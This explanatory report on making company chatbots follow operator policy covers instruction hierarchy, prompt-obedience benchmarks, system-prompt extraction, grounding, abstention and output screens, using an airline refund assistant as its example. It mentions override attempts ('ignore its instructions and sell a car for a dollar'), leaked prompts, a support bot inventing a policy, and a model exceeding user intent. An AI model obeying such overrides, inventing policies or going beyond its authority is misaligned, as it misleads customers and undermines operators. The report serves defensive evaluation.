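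Guo and colleagues used a program as the grader because models can misjudge whether an answer obeys the system prompt. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that when a system prompt and a user conflict, model graders tend to score the answer that follows the user higher. An airline that uses a model to grade its chatbot's logs could therefore give high scores to answers that break its own system prompt.

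The training worked fairly well. When operator and user conflicted, the share of correct answers rose from 83% to 95%, according to OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026). With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe answers fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. General quality dropped slightly, and the model won 66% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

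### The published rules

The October 2025 Model Spec sets out the full ranking. Root rules, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules. The operator's instructions come next, then the customer's, then default guidelines that either of them can change. Quoted text, tool outputs and the model's own earlier answers have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some.

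Models are supposed to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. In one of the Spec's examples, a car dealer's bot has authority to offer deals from a catalogue. If a user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar, it should decline, even though its prompt doesn't mention one-dollar cars.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the aim as good judgment in situations that instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that operators still direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model within the operators' limits. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions and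 found that the ranking was fundamentally unchanged but the guidance on the letter and spirit of instructions was longer. The new text warns against following instructions only literally, which fails in cases their writer did not anticipate, and against privately deciding what somebody really wants.

An operator should be able to read the Spec as a description of what the supplier is aiming for. OpenAI said in October that its models do not yet fully reflect it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons, including that training can never cover every situation that comes up in real use, however much effort goes into it. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

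### The refund policy as a prompt

Anthropic, another supplier, publishes sample system prompts for company chatbots. They state the bot's role, list its directives and supply a fixed sentence for declining a request. A prompt for the airline's refund assistant could follow the same pattern:

> You are the airline's refund assistant. Discuss only refunds.
>
> 1. A customer who cancels within 24 hours of booking gets a full refund.
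> 2. A customer whose flight the airline cancels gets a full refund.
> 3. Otherwise, business tickets are refundable. Economy tickets are refundable only if the customer's travel insurance covers the reason for cancelling.
> 4. Tell customers about every refund they are due.
> 5. Never promise a refund.
>
> If you cannot help, say: "Our staff will need to look at this."

Under Rule 3, the customer who booked by accident on Monday and asked for a refund on Thursday does not get one.

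Suppose the airline moves a customer's flight from nine in the morning to nine at night, and she no longer wants to go. The airline has not cancelled the flight, so read literally, rule 3 applies and her uninsured economy ticket is worthless. But rule 2 is presumably meant for customers whom the airline has let down, and a twelve-hour change lets her down about as badly as a cancellation. The spirit of the prompt was easy to see with the one-dollar car, but here the airline's own managers might disagree about it, and the model may give different answers to customers in the same situation.

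Telling the assistant to use its fixed sentence whenever the rules do not cover a case would fix this only if the model detects that the case is not covered. In this prompt, the word "otherwise" makes rule 3 apply to every remaining case, so this one appears to be covered. The airline will probably discover the gap when someone complains.

Rules 4 and 5 conflict. When a customer whose flight the airline has cancelled asks, "So I will get my money back?", rule 4 calls for a yes, but a yes is a promise of the kind rule 5 is meant to prevent. Ranking the sources doesn't help, because both rules come from the airline. OpenAI's Spec lets a later message override an earlier one of the same rank, but these rules are in a single message. The model therefore has to guess what the airline meant. If it follows rule 5, it withholds a refund she is owed, and if it follows rule 4, it makes a commitment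 the airline tried to prevent.

Better drafting removes this conflict. Rule 5 could read "State what the policy provides, but never say that we have approved a refund." But somebody has to find the conflict first, which means comparing ten pairs of rules in a prompt with five rules and 190 pairs in a prompt with twenty.

### How often models obey

Models also follow rules less reliably as the list gets longer, even when the rules don't conflict. Mu and colleagues took the prompt of a text adventure game and added between one and twenty rules, each telling the model to print certain words under a certain condition. They ran 100 automatically checked tests at each length, using prepared messages to trigger the rules. The models, which dated from early 2025, did reasonably well with a few rules, but every model's pass rate approached zero as the number grew towards twenty, even without hostile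 users or long conversations. The real system prompts they collected contained 5.1 such rules on average, though some had many more.

Those models are old, and current ones can surely handle longer lists. The result still gives operators a reason to keep prompts short. Most operators lengthen them instead, because adding a sentence is the easiest response to each new complaint.

A more recent test, *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), has 499 scenarios in which a user's message conflicts with one rule in the system prompt, and 299 in which it does not. In some conflicts the user asks outright for what the rule forbids, while in others the user makes an innocent request that could lead the model to break the rule, such as asking for "a couple of examples" when the prompt forbids the word "example". Across 32 model configurations, with five runs each, the models followed the rule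 96.6% of the time without a conflict and 84.6% with one.

The choice of model matters a great deal. Among the twelve that McCauley and colleagues report in detail, GPT 5.4 kept the rule in 98.3% of conflicts and Qwen 3, an open-weight model, in 60.4%. Results also varied by the kind of rule. Models were good at staying within permitted topics and opinions (93.8%) but much worse at keeping required details in their answers (68.7%). An airline would face this problem if it required the words "subject to approval by our staff" in every answer and a customer asked for a plain yes or no.

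Firmer wording helps models keep a rule. On 99 of the conflicts, McCauley and colleagues compared a bare rule with one that also told the model to disregard attempts to override it. Obedience rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. When they added a scripted refusal as well, the score fell to 85.0%, but a pass then also required giving that refusal, so the lower score does not show that models broke the original rule more often.

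*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites a less encouraging 2025 test, in which telling the model how instruction sources rank did little good. This is compatible with McCauley and colleagues' finding, since they reinforced a particular rule and the 2025 test used a general statement about priority. An operator would do better to strengthen the three or four most important rules than to open the prompt with a paragraph on which instructions take priority. McCauley and colleagues work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security and so has an interest in finding weaknesses, but their figures for the best models are favorable.

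Each of their scenarios contains a single user message. Real customers write back, and there are two reasons to expect the model to obey the system prompt less as they do. The prompt becomes a smaller part of the text the model works from, and the model's own mistakes become part of that text. If the assistant writes in its second answer that the ticket "may qualify", it may build on that phrase when the customer brings it up again in her eighth message. In its Spec, OpenAI tells models not to let their earlier answers affect how they interpret higher-ranking instructions, which suggests that it knows about the problem.

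This problem has been measured less than it should be. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* also cites a 2024 study that found that control through a system prompt is brittle over several turns. Mu and colleagues built 504 cases that try to distract a model with up to twenty examples of an unrelated task, half of them spread over several rounds of conversation. GPT-5 Mini passed 88% of these in OpenAI's tests, and 95% after the training described above.

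*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports the test that most closely resembles the refund desk. It uses the airline tasks of τ²-bench, which put several pages of company policy in the system prompt and run over many turns. Each model attempted each of 50 tasks four times, and a task counted as a success only if all four attempts succeeded.

| Tasks completed in all four attempts | GPT 5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
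|---|---|---|
| All 50 tasks | 46% | 72% |
| 24 tasks where the model must refuse | 75% | 95.8% |
| 26 tasks where the model must make a change | 19.2% | 50% |

The refusals row is the most relevant to an assistant that cannot change bookings. GPT 5.4 passed all four attempts on 18 of the 24 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 23. This standard is strict, since one failed attempt fails the task, but an airline that answers the same question thousands of times a month needs that consistency. As with the original τ-bench, faulty tasks may explain some of the failures, and the assistant may have told the customer something false in some of the successes.

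None of these tests varies conversation length while holding everything else fixed, so an airline cannot learn from them whether to worry after five messages or after fifty. It could compare error rates in early and late answers in its own logs, but the customers who write fifty messages probably also have harder cases.

### The case that newer models have solved this

There is good evidence that this weakness is temporary. In the test by McCauley and colleagues, GPT 5.2 kept the rule in 90.8% of conflicts and its successor GPT 5.4 in 98.3%. When the rule was worded firmly, GPT 5.4 kept it in all 99 scenarios on all five runs. Newer models are now in service and may well do better.

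OpenAI's broader test shows a less steady improvement. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested a series of models on 596 short conversations, each covering one clause of the Spec. The conversations contained everyday requests without tricks. In one, the operator's prompt allows a single haiku per reply and the user asks for three. Compliance rose from 72% of conversations for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, then levelled off, with the later GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they do not weight the clauses, which range from honesty to tone, by importance.

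A locked system prompt is most reliable when it states a single, clear, firmly worded rule, which the best models now follow almost every time. But a model that passes all 99 scenarios in a test could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. If one in ten of the airline's 100,000 monthly conversations contained a conflict with the rule, that rate would mean 300 failures a month.

Better training in whose instructions take priority helps much less when a model must apply a whole policy. GPT 5.4 kept 98.3% of single rules under conflict but completed only 46% of the airline tasks in all four attempts. Those tasks required it to find the rule that applied, check the facts against it and keep several conditions in mind while a customer argued. A model can respect the airline's authority and still misapply its policy. A newer model can also be less restrained than the one before it. OpenAI's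 system card for GPT-5.6 reports that, in coding tasks, the model went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Deliberate circumvention also still works sometimes. When human testers adapted their attempts, GPT-5 Mini resisted in 63.8% of cases before the extra training and 88.2% after it.

An operator can therefore reasonably use the system prompt to set the bot's subject, tone and ordinary behaviour, where an occasional lapse does little harm. If a sentence must never appear, the operator also needs a safeguard outside the model. The Hamm clinic, for example, used a keyword filter in addition to its prompt instruction.

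### Why the prompt should not have to stay secret

Many operators tell the model not to reveal its system prompt, but that instruction is part of the prompt, and the model may fail to follow it just as it may fail to follow the rest. In the tests by McCauley and colleagues, models kept rules against disclosing information in 82.0% of conflicts, and GPT 5.4 did so in 95.5%. If each request for the text had an independent 4.5% chance of success, there would be about a 1% chance that the prompt stayed secret after a hundred requests, and one person who succeeds can post it publicly. Mu and colleagues took many of their research prompts from two public collections of prompts extracted from user-built assistants in OpenAI's GPT Store.

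Keeping the system prompt secret has some value, because a person who has read the exact wording can look for gaps in it, and a competitor may learn how the operator works. Asking the model to keep the prompt confidential takes little effort. But the operator should judge the safety of its system as if the prompt were on its website, and leave out anything that would be harmful to publish, such as passwords, discount codes or the amount below which staff approve claims without checking.

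Some rules work only while customers do not know them. For example, a τ²-bench rule reserves certificates for passengers who ask for compensation. Once the prompt leaks, passengers will know to ask. An airline with such a rule can leave it out of the prompt and let its staff decide on compensation. The refund rules do not need to be secret, since the airline wants customers to know them.

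## Limiting answers to approved sources and wording

The imaginary airline's refund policy fits into a system prompt, but a real airline's conditions run to many pages, and models follow a prompt less reliably as it gains more rules. Operators therefore tend to keep their rules in a separate collection of approved documents and have the chatbot base its answers on them. How tightly this limits the answers depends on whether the operator or the model chooses the wording.

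With free generation, the software retrieves a few passages and the model composes an answer from them. With cited generation, the model must also name the passage behind each statement, and the software compares the two before the customer sees the answer. With pre-approved answers, staff write every answer in advance and the software only chooses which one to send. The customer who booked an economy ticket by accident on Monday and asks for a refund on Thursday might receive:

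- under free generation, "Unfortunately, accidental bookings aren't normally refundable after 24 hours."
- under cited generation, "Your economy ticket is refundable only if your insurance covers your reason for cancelling (refund policy, line 3)."
- from a pre-approved set, "We cannot refund an uninsured economy ticket more than 24 hours after booking, unless we cancelled the flight."

The freely generated answer adds the word "normally," which is not in the policy. A customer could infer that the airline sometimes makes exceptions for accidents, but it makes none.

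### How correct documents produce wrong answers

The Hamm clinic's chatbot invented medical titles even though its documents contained no false claims about them. There are four steps between the documents and the answer, and each can introduce an error.

The software first splits the documents into short passages. If it splits line 3 of the airline's policy just before "only if", one passage ends with "an economy ticket is refundable", and an answer based on it will be false. Splitting the policy between lines is also a problem, because line 3 begins with "otherwise" and means little without lines 1 and 2. Text can go missing even before the split. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) describes a tool that answers questions about websites' privacy policies. The tool had captured four policies only partially, which led to 13 incomplete answers.

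Which search method works better can depend on the language model. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested two search methods with four language models on questions about the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. One method finds passages that share words with the question, and the other finds passages with a similar meaning. GPT-5 made an unsupported claim in 20% of its GDPR answers with the word search and 36% with the search by meaning. For GPT-4, the rate fell from 31% with the word search to 20% with the search by meaning. Operators therefore have to test the search method and the model together, and test again whenever they change either.

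The software then ranks the passages and gives the model only the few that rank highest. If the customer writes that she booked by accident, the line about flights the airline has cancelled may rank too low to reach the model. Ranking by similarity also ignores dates, so last year's refund policy, which is still correct for tickets sold last year, can outrank the current one. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that addresses this by tagging each document with its product, language and date, and searching only the newest version of the collection.

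In the last step, the model writes the answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, lists several reasons it still goes wrong here: the passages may be on the right topic without containing the answer, they may conflict, or the model may overlook a detail in the middle of a long text. Where the passages leave a gap, the model can fill it from its training data, so an airline's refund chatbot could draw on other airlines' policies. Larger document collections make all of this harder. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) had models act as bank support agents with about 700 interlinked documents, and the models struggled both to find the right documents and to apply their policies.

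Chatbots may leave out relevant conditions more often than they invent information. In the privacy-policy study, 12 of 368 answers ignored or left out relevant information unless the user asked for it, and five contained hallucinations. A refund assistant is especially prone to omissions because customers ask only about the reason they have in mind. The customer with the accidental booking doesn't know that it matters whether the airline has since cancelled her flight, so she doesn't ask.

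For a short policy, the best fix is to skip retrieval. The airline can give the model all three lines every time, so that none gets separated from the others or left out. For a longer policy, it can store each rule and its exceptions in one passage and have the software attach related passages automatically.

### How often grounded chatbots go wrong

The most realistic figure comes from a South Korean field test of a working financial chatbot that answered from retrieved documents, reported in *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Human assessors flagged 960 of its 2,265 answers as faulty. Experts then examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, which implies a rate of about 22% for the whole set. This estimate assumes that the unexamined flagged answers contained the same share of hallucinations and that the 1,305 unflagged answers contained none, so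 the true rate may be higher.

| Study | Chatbot | Sample | Grader | Answers with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Korean financial service | 2,265 answers | People | About 22% |
| Das and colleagues | Eight legal test systems | 317 questions | Software, claim by claim | 8–48% |
| Wang and colleagues | LinkedIn support, three basic retrieval designs | 100 support cases | A model | 4.8–6.2% |
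| *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* | Privacy-policy tool | 368 answers | Researchers | 1.4% |

The rates are hard to compare, partly because the answers differ in length. In the legal study, GPT-5 with word search got 1.5% of its GDPR claims wrong, but its answers contained about 18 claims each, so a fifth of the answers had at least one unsupported claim. If errors were independent, an answer with three claims would contain an error about 4% of the time (1 − 0.985³). An operator can therefore reduce false statements by keeping answers short, although a short answer is also more likely to leave out a condition.

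Das and colleagues also report figures that count only claims contradicting the evidence. These should never exceed the figures for all unsupported claims, but in several cases they do, so they are best ignored.

LinkedIn's full system, which is explicitly instructed to answer from the retrieved articles and not from the model's memory, did far better than the basic designs. Wang and colleagues report hallucinations in under 0.1% of its answers. Their test was too imprecise to establish a rate that low, because the grading model's judgments matched those of human reviewers only 87% of the time and there were only 100 support cases, though each was run several times. The drop from about 5% is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Only 87.8% of the full system's answers dealt with everything the customer had asked.

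Most of these tests used models that are now old. LinkedIn's system ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the best model in the legal study was GPT-5. Current models should do better, but they still make errors. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (November 2026) tested eight assistants on questions about the EU's AI Act. On the 34 questions rated easy, 16.6% of answers failed at least one test of correctness. The study tested complete assistants, so it cannot show how many of these failures retrieval would prevent.

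Expensive specialist products have had similar problems. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading legal research tools hallucinated more than 17% of the time. *SoK* puts the worst result at 33%, contrary to the vendors' claims. Tax firms' chatbots generally draw on official guidance that accountants and tax lawyers have reviewed. The US Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) reported that when the *Washington Post* informally tested two of them in 2024, up to half of the answers were inaccurate or irrelevant.

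Error rates also depend on what customers believe when they ask. Das and colleagues had a legal expert write 142 further questions, some of which contained a false assumption. On the GDPR, all six systems tested did worst on the questions with false assumptions. GPT-5 with word search gave an unsupported answer to 31% of them, against 16% of general questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers are particularly exposed, because they describe their problems in everyday terms and repeat popular misconceptions. The traveller who writes "Since my ticket is refundable, how do I claim?" is doing this. A test with only neutral questions will understate how often she gets a wrong answer.

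### Requiring a source for every statement

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding program made by Anysphere, found that it logged them out whenever they switched devices. One wrote to customer support and was told, in an email signed "Sam", that the program allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature" (quoted in eWeek). Sam was a chatbot and the policy did not exist, but the user posted the reply online, and *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that other users then cancelled their subscriptions. Anysphere's co-founder, Michael Truell, apologised for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was investigating a bug.

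Whatever documents Sam had, none can have contained that policy. A rule that every statement needs a source is aimed at this kind of invention. A check can work in three steps:

1. A program confirms that each statement in the draft names a passage, and that the search retrieved this passage for this question.
2. The program confirms that any sums, dates and quoted words in the statement also appear in the passage.
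3. A second model judges whether the passage supports the statement.

Steps 1 and 2 follow fixed rules and reliably catch a made-up source or figure. They might not have stopped Sam from claiming a limit of one device, because Sam could have cited a real page about account security. Only step 3 checks whether the cited page supports the claim, and it can be wrong.

Cho and colleagues tested how well models do this by planting subtle errors in sound answers about Korean finance and asking models to tell the sound answers from the flawed ones. GPT-5 caught 81% of the errors and passed 97% of the sound answers. If the airline sends one answer in each of its 100,000 monthly conversations and 5% of its drafts contain an unsupported claim, a checker with those rates would let through about 950 bad answers a month instead of 5,000. It would also block about 3,000 good ones. The planted errors were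 deliberately hard to spot and newer models probably catch more, but the airline would still have to measure the miss rate on its own policy.

When a draft fails the check, the software can block it or try to repair it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared deleting an unsupported claim, replacing it with a sentence from the source, and having a model rewrite it. Rewriting reduced the share of answers with hallucinations by 28, 21 or 1.5 percentage points, depending on which of three models graded the answers. By all three models' grades, deletion left fewer hallucinations than rewriting. The source sentences sometimes made no sense in context, as when one about a restaurant's menu replaced a claim about its ambience.

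Deleting only the sentences that a checker rejects is risky in a refund answer. For example, a draft might say, "Economy tickets are refundable. You need insurance that covers illness." The policy does not mention illness, so the checker may reject the second sentence. With that sentence deleted, the customer would see the promise of a refund but not the insurance requirement. For answers with legal consequences, blocking the whole draft is safer.

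Even a perfect citation check won't catch an answer that leaves out a relevant line. One remedy is to require every answer about a refund to cite all three lines, including those that do not apply. A fixed rule can then reject any draft that omits line 2, on flights the airline cancelled, though the model may still misapply that line.

### Answers written in advance

If staff write every answer, the chatbot cannot invent a policy, and lawyers can read everything it will tell a customer. For the airline's three lines, five answers might be enough: one for a booking less than 24 hours old, one for a flight the airline cancelled, one for a business ticket, and two for economy tickets, one with suitable insurance and one without.

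The software can still choose the wrong approved answer. Suppose a customer writes, "I want a refund for my cancelled flight." She cancelled it herself, but the software selects the answer for flights the airline cancelled, which reads, "You will receive a full refund." Lawyers approved the wording, but in reply to her it is a false commitment. The airline would be in no better position than if a model had made the sentence up, because the sentence is plainly the airline's own.

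To avoid giving a customer the wrong answer, the airline can use fixed rules that select the answer from the ticket type and flight status, which the assistant can look up, instead of from the customer's wording. This is harder for insurance questions, because somebody has to decide whether a policy covers the customer's reason. The airline can also write each answer so that it stays true, even if unhelpful, when the wrong customer receives it: "If we cancelled your flight, you will receive a full refund. If you cancelled it yourself, other rules apply." Answers like this are longer and less satisfying.

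Larger policies are harder to cover with approved answers. An answer that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions may need up to 1,024 versions, more than any legal department will write. Staff write general answers instead, and customers have to work out how the rules apply to them.

The US tax agency, the IRS, has run a chatbot of this older kind since December 2021. It answers questions about unpaid taxes and late returns with prepared texts and contains no generative AI. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA, tested it in March 2025 and published the results in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026). The auditors followed 206 routes through the chatbot's menus and found 29 responses, or 14%, that needed improvement. Some had broken links, and one offered a form without explaining how to fill it in. The auditors also typed 53 terms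 into the search box. For 44 of them, or 83%, the chatbot either failed to recognise the term or gave an insufficient response. It did not recognise "Debit Card", for instance, and showed its opening menu again. In some cases it displayed programming code.

None of the failures the auditors describe is an invented tax rule, so the design achieved its main aim. The gap between 14% and 83% shows that it broke down when people typed their own terms. A typed term has to match one the staff had thought of, whereas someone who clicks on a menu option chooses the question directly. Both figures are rough, because the auditors chose the terms and did not weight them by how often taxpayers use them.

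The agency also had no way of noticing the problem. The chatbot ended its sessions with a two-question survey, but officials told TIGTA that nobody collected or reviewed the responses. The IRS says it has since corrected the links and answers, although TIGTA (2026) lists the recommendation to do so as open.

Canada's tax agency had a similar experience with Charlie, a rule-based chatbot (CFJC Today, *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI*, 2025). The country's Auditor General asked it six questions, and it answered two accurately, while publicly available AI tools got five right, according to a committee record on openparliament.ca. Six questions are too few to prove much. In November 2025 the agency replaced Charlie with a generative version that scored about 90% in the agency's own tests before release, compared with 70% for the old one at one stage (Unpublished,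 *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, 2025). The new version can answer more questions, but the agency can no longer guarantee that staff have approved every sentence.

An operator can combine the two designs by having a language model interpret the question and select a prepared answer. This should help with the IRS chatbot's worst problem, understanding questions, since a language model will probably recognize a term like "debit card". But the model can still select the wrong answer. LinkedIn tested prompts for a model that only had to choose between searching the help articles and sending the customer to a consultant. The best prompt chose correctly on 73% of 30 messages. The model was small and the messages may have been difficult, but the airline should test the selection step as carefully as it would test free generation.

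### When no approved source answers

Sometimes a chatbot should give no answer, which researchers call abstention. Cursor's support bot should have done this when customers asked about the logouts. The company had not yet found the true explanation, so no citation rule or set of approved texts could have supplied it. The bot's only correct response was to say that it did not know and pass the message to a person. Several such messages in one morning might have alerted the company to the bug.

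The simplest way to make a chatbot decline questions it cannot answer is to instruct it to do so. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025), a chatbot for Indian consumer complaints, was instructed to say that it does not know whenever its documents contain no answer. Models differ greatly in how they apply such a rule. Cho and colleagues gave two models 404 questions, about 50 of which could not be answered from the documents provided. GPT-4o wrongly answered 14 of the unanswerable questions, but it also declined 186 answerable ones, more than half of the total it could have answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined only three answerable questions but answered 44 unanswerable ones. Software identified refusals by keywords, so it may have counted some partial answers as refusals, and both models are old. Still, an airline that switched from one to the other without changing its prompt would have greatly changed how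 often its chatbot declined questions.

Automated grading can make this worse. When GPT-5 graded answers in the same study, it marked only 35% of justified refusals as justified. An operator that tunes its chatbot to score well with such a grader will train it to answer when it should refuse.

How cautious should the assistant be? Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, L the loss if it is wrong, and h the cost of declining and having staff reply. Answering is cheaper on average when

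p × L < h

If a staff reply costs $8 and a wrong promise costs $400, the assistant should answer only when the risk of error is below 2%. For a question about which form to use, where a mistake costs $20, it can answer when the risk is below 40%. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar calculation for an automated tax adviser that can pass a case to a human expert at a fixed price. It calculates the cost of an error from the tax owed and the 20% US penalty for a substantial underpayment, and assumes that the system's operator pays that cost.

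That assumption matters because the airline does not naturally bear all the costs of declining. If a customer who is owed $400 gives up after an unhelpful reply, the airline keeps the money. If h includes only staff time, the assistant will decline too often from the customers' point of view.

There is some evidence that people do give up. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) gave some American households access to a chatbot that helped them appeal their property tax. Of those with access, 50.5% filed an appeal without a human agent, compared with 41.4% of those without. The effect was smaller among disadvantaged households. A chatbot that declines to help presumably leaves people about as likely to appeal as those who had no access.

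Sending customers to staff does not guarantee them an answer either. TIGTA found that 54% of the IRS's live chats with employees in 2023 and 2024 ended unresolved. In 40% of these, the taxpayer left before reaching anyone, though the auditors considered the underlying records unreliable. In Canada, tax agency staff accurately answered only 17% of questions about individual taxes, according to the government's *Canada Revenue Agency’s contact centres*.

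The wording of an abstention also has legal weight. An assistant that finds no applicable rule can truthfully say, "I can't find a rule that covers your case, so I am passing it to our staff." If it instead says, "You are not entitled to a refund," it makes a claim about the policy that may be false. If one missing fact would determine the answer, such as whether the customer has insurance, the assistant should ask for it before handing the case to staff.

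The hardest cases are those in which the system does not detect that its sources leave the question unanswered. For example, line 3 appears to cover the flight that the airline moved by twelve hours. A freely generated answer might grant or refuse the refund. A cited answer would refuse it and point to line 3, and the check would pass that answer. A pre-approved set would produce the text for uninsured economy tickets. The airline can prevent all of these answers with a fixed rule that sends the customer to staff whenever her booking shows a large schedule change, but only after somebody has noticed the gap. To find such gaps early, staff need to read a sample of the refusals as well as the complaints, because most customers will believe a confident refusal that cites a line number.

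## Screening messages and answers

Besides checking citations, operators screen text for abuse, private data, forbidden subjects and unauthorised promises. They use word lists, classifiers, or a second language model given a written policy.

### How each kind of screen decides

A keyword filter blocks any text that contains a word or phrase on its list. *Create your guardrail*, the manual for a set of screens sold by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives profanity and competitors' names as typical entries. A keyword filter has no threshold, so the operator makes it stricter by adding entries. If the airline lists "full refund", the filter will block "We cannot offer a full refund" but pass "You'll get all your money back". Patterns can account for a little context, for instance by blocking "refund" unless the next word is "policy", but nobody can list every way of promising money.

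A classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to tell forbidden text from acceptable text. It takes in a message or an answer, sometimes with the conversation before it, and returns a score. The software blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. Amazon's classifier rates its confidence that a text is harmful as none, low, medium or high in each of six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attacks on the prompt. The operator picks a filter strength for each category, as AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains. At low strength, the filter blocks only text rated harmful with high confidence, while at high strength it also blocks text rated harmful with medium or low confidence.

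The sensible way to choose a threshold is to run the classifier on labelled examples that played no part in its training and count the misses and false alarms at each setting. *PGuard* (2026), a screen that works from the answering model's internal state, gets its thresholds this way, with separate ones for users' messages and for answers. (An operator that rents its model usually has no access to that internal state, so the supplier would have to install such a screen.)

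A good classifier can still miss harmful messages if the threshold for action is too high. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms on platforms with young users. Among the English messages about gambling, the service gave every harmful message a higher risk score than any harmless one, yet it recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones. A somewhat lower threshold would have caught them all with no false alarms in that test.

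A model that reads a policy takes the policy and a message or answer as input and returns a verdict, often with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one that any operator can download and run. The airline could give it the rule "Block any answer that promises money unless the booking qualifies under line 1 or 2" and change that rule the next day without collecting any examples. OpenAI recommends this kind of screen when rules change quickly, cases are subtle, or the operator has too few examples to train a classifier. Classifiers are much faster, however, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that those trained on tens of thousands of good examples can also perform better.

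If such a model returns only "allowed" or "forbidden", the wording of the policy determines how strict the screening is, as a threshold otherwise would. Changing "Block answers that promise money" to "Block answers that a customer could read as promising money" will catch more commitments but also block more good answers. An operator that edits its policy for clarity may therefore unintentionally change both error rates.

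### Harmful, forbidden and false answers

Suppose the assistant tells the customer with the uninsured economy ticket, "No problem, you will receive a full refund within five days." None of Amazon's six harm categories covers this sentence. Most ready-made content filters would also miss it because they are built to catch harmful content. An airline could turn every setting on such a filter to maximum and still have no protection against false promises.

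Catching breaches of company policy requires a different screen. AWS lets operators describe topics to block, such as investment advice in a bank's chatbot. This works for subjects such as unlicensed legal or medical advice, but a refund assistant has to discuss refunds, so it needs a screen that separates permitted statements about refunds from forbidden ones. AWS also sells a tool that checks answers against logical rules the operator has written, which comes closer to doing this.

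False statements need another check. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes one that scores each answer between 0 and 1 for how well a source text supports it, and blocks answers below the operator's threshold. The manual gives 0.7 as a reasonable starting point for conversations, but the default version of the check does not support conversational use. It lowers the score for anything missing from the source, including fair inferences and friendly phrases, so "I'm sorry your plans changed" could lower an accurate answer's score. The operator has to select the other version, and reselect it with every settings update, or the service returns to the default.

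A screen's inputs matter as much as its type. Line 2 of the refund policy supports the sentence "You will receive a full refund" if the airline cancelled the flight. The sentence is false for the customer with the accidental booking only because of facts in her booking record. A screen that receives the policy and the answer, but not the booking record, cannot tell the two cases apart.

A check on the assistant's answers also needs the earlier messages. If a customer asks, "So I will get my money back?" and the assistant replies, "Yes, that's right," the reply on its own contains no promise. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports this kind of weakness in the automatic quality check of a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The check ran on generated test conversations, and people then read the transcripts. In one batch they found nine recurring faults,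 of which the check had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, and the check had flagged none. The faults it missed tended to involve several messages, such as a drink in the cart that the customer had not ordered.

The model behind that check did note a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its score sheet had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and it filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and carts under brand voice. The software that passed or failed each conversation did not use those scores. An operator can pay for a capable screen and still have a system that doesn't act on its verdicts, which is easy to test for by feeding in a few answers that the screen should block.

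### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even a screen with low error rates can be wrong most of the times it blocks an answer, because forbidden answers are rare. Suppose the assistant writes 100,000 answers a month and 0.5% of them, or 500, contain a forbidden commitment. The screen misses 5% of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the other 99,500. It therefore stops 475 forbidden answers, misses 25, and blocks 1,990 good ones. Of its 2,465 blocks, 475 are right, or about one in five.

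In general, if p is the share of answers that are forbidden, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of blocks that are right = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

The table applies this formula to 100,000 answers.

| Forbidden answers | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Commitments stopped | Good answers blocked | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 2% | 475 | 1,990 | 19% |
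| 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 495 | 1,990 | 20% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 0.2% | 475 | 199 | 70% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 95 | 1,998 | 5% |
| 5% | 5% | 2% | 4,750 | 1,900 | 71% |

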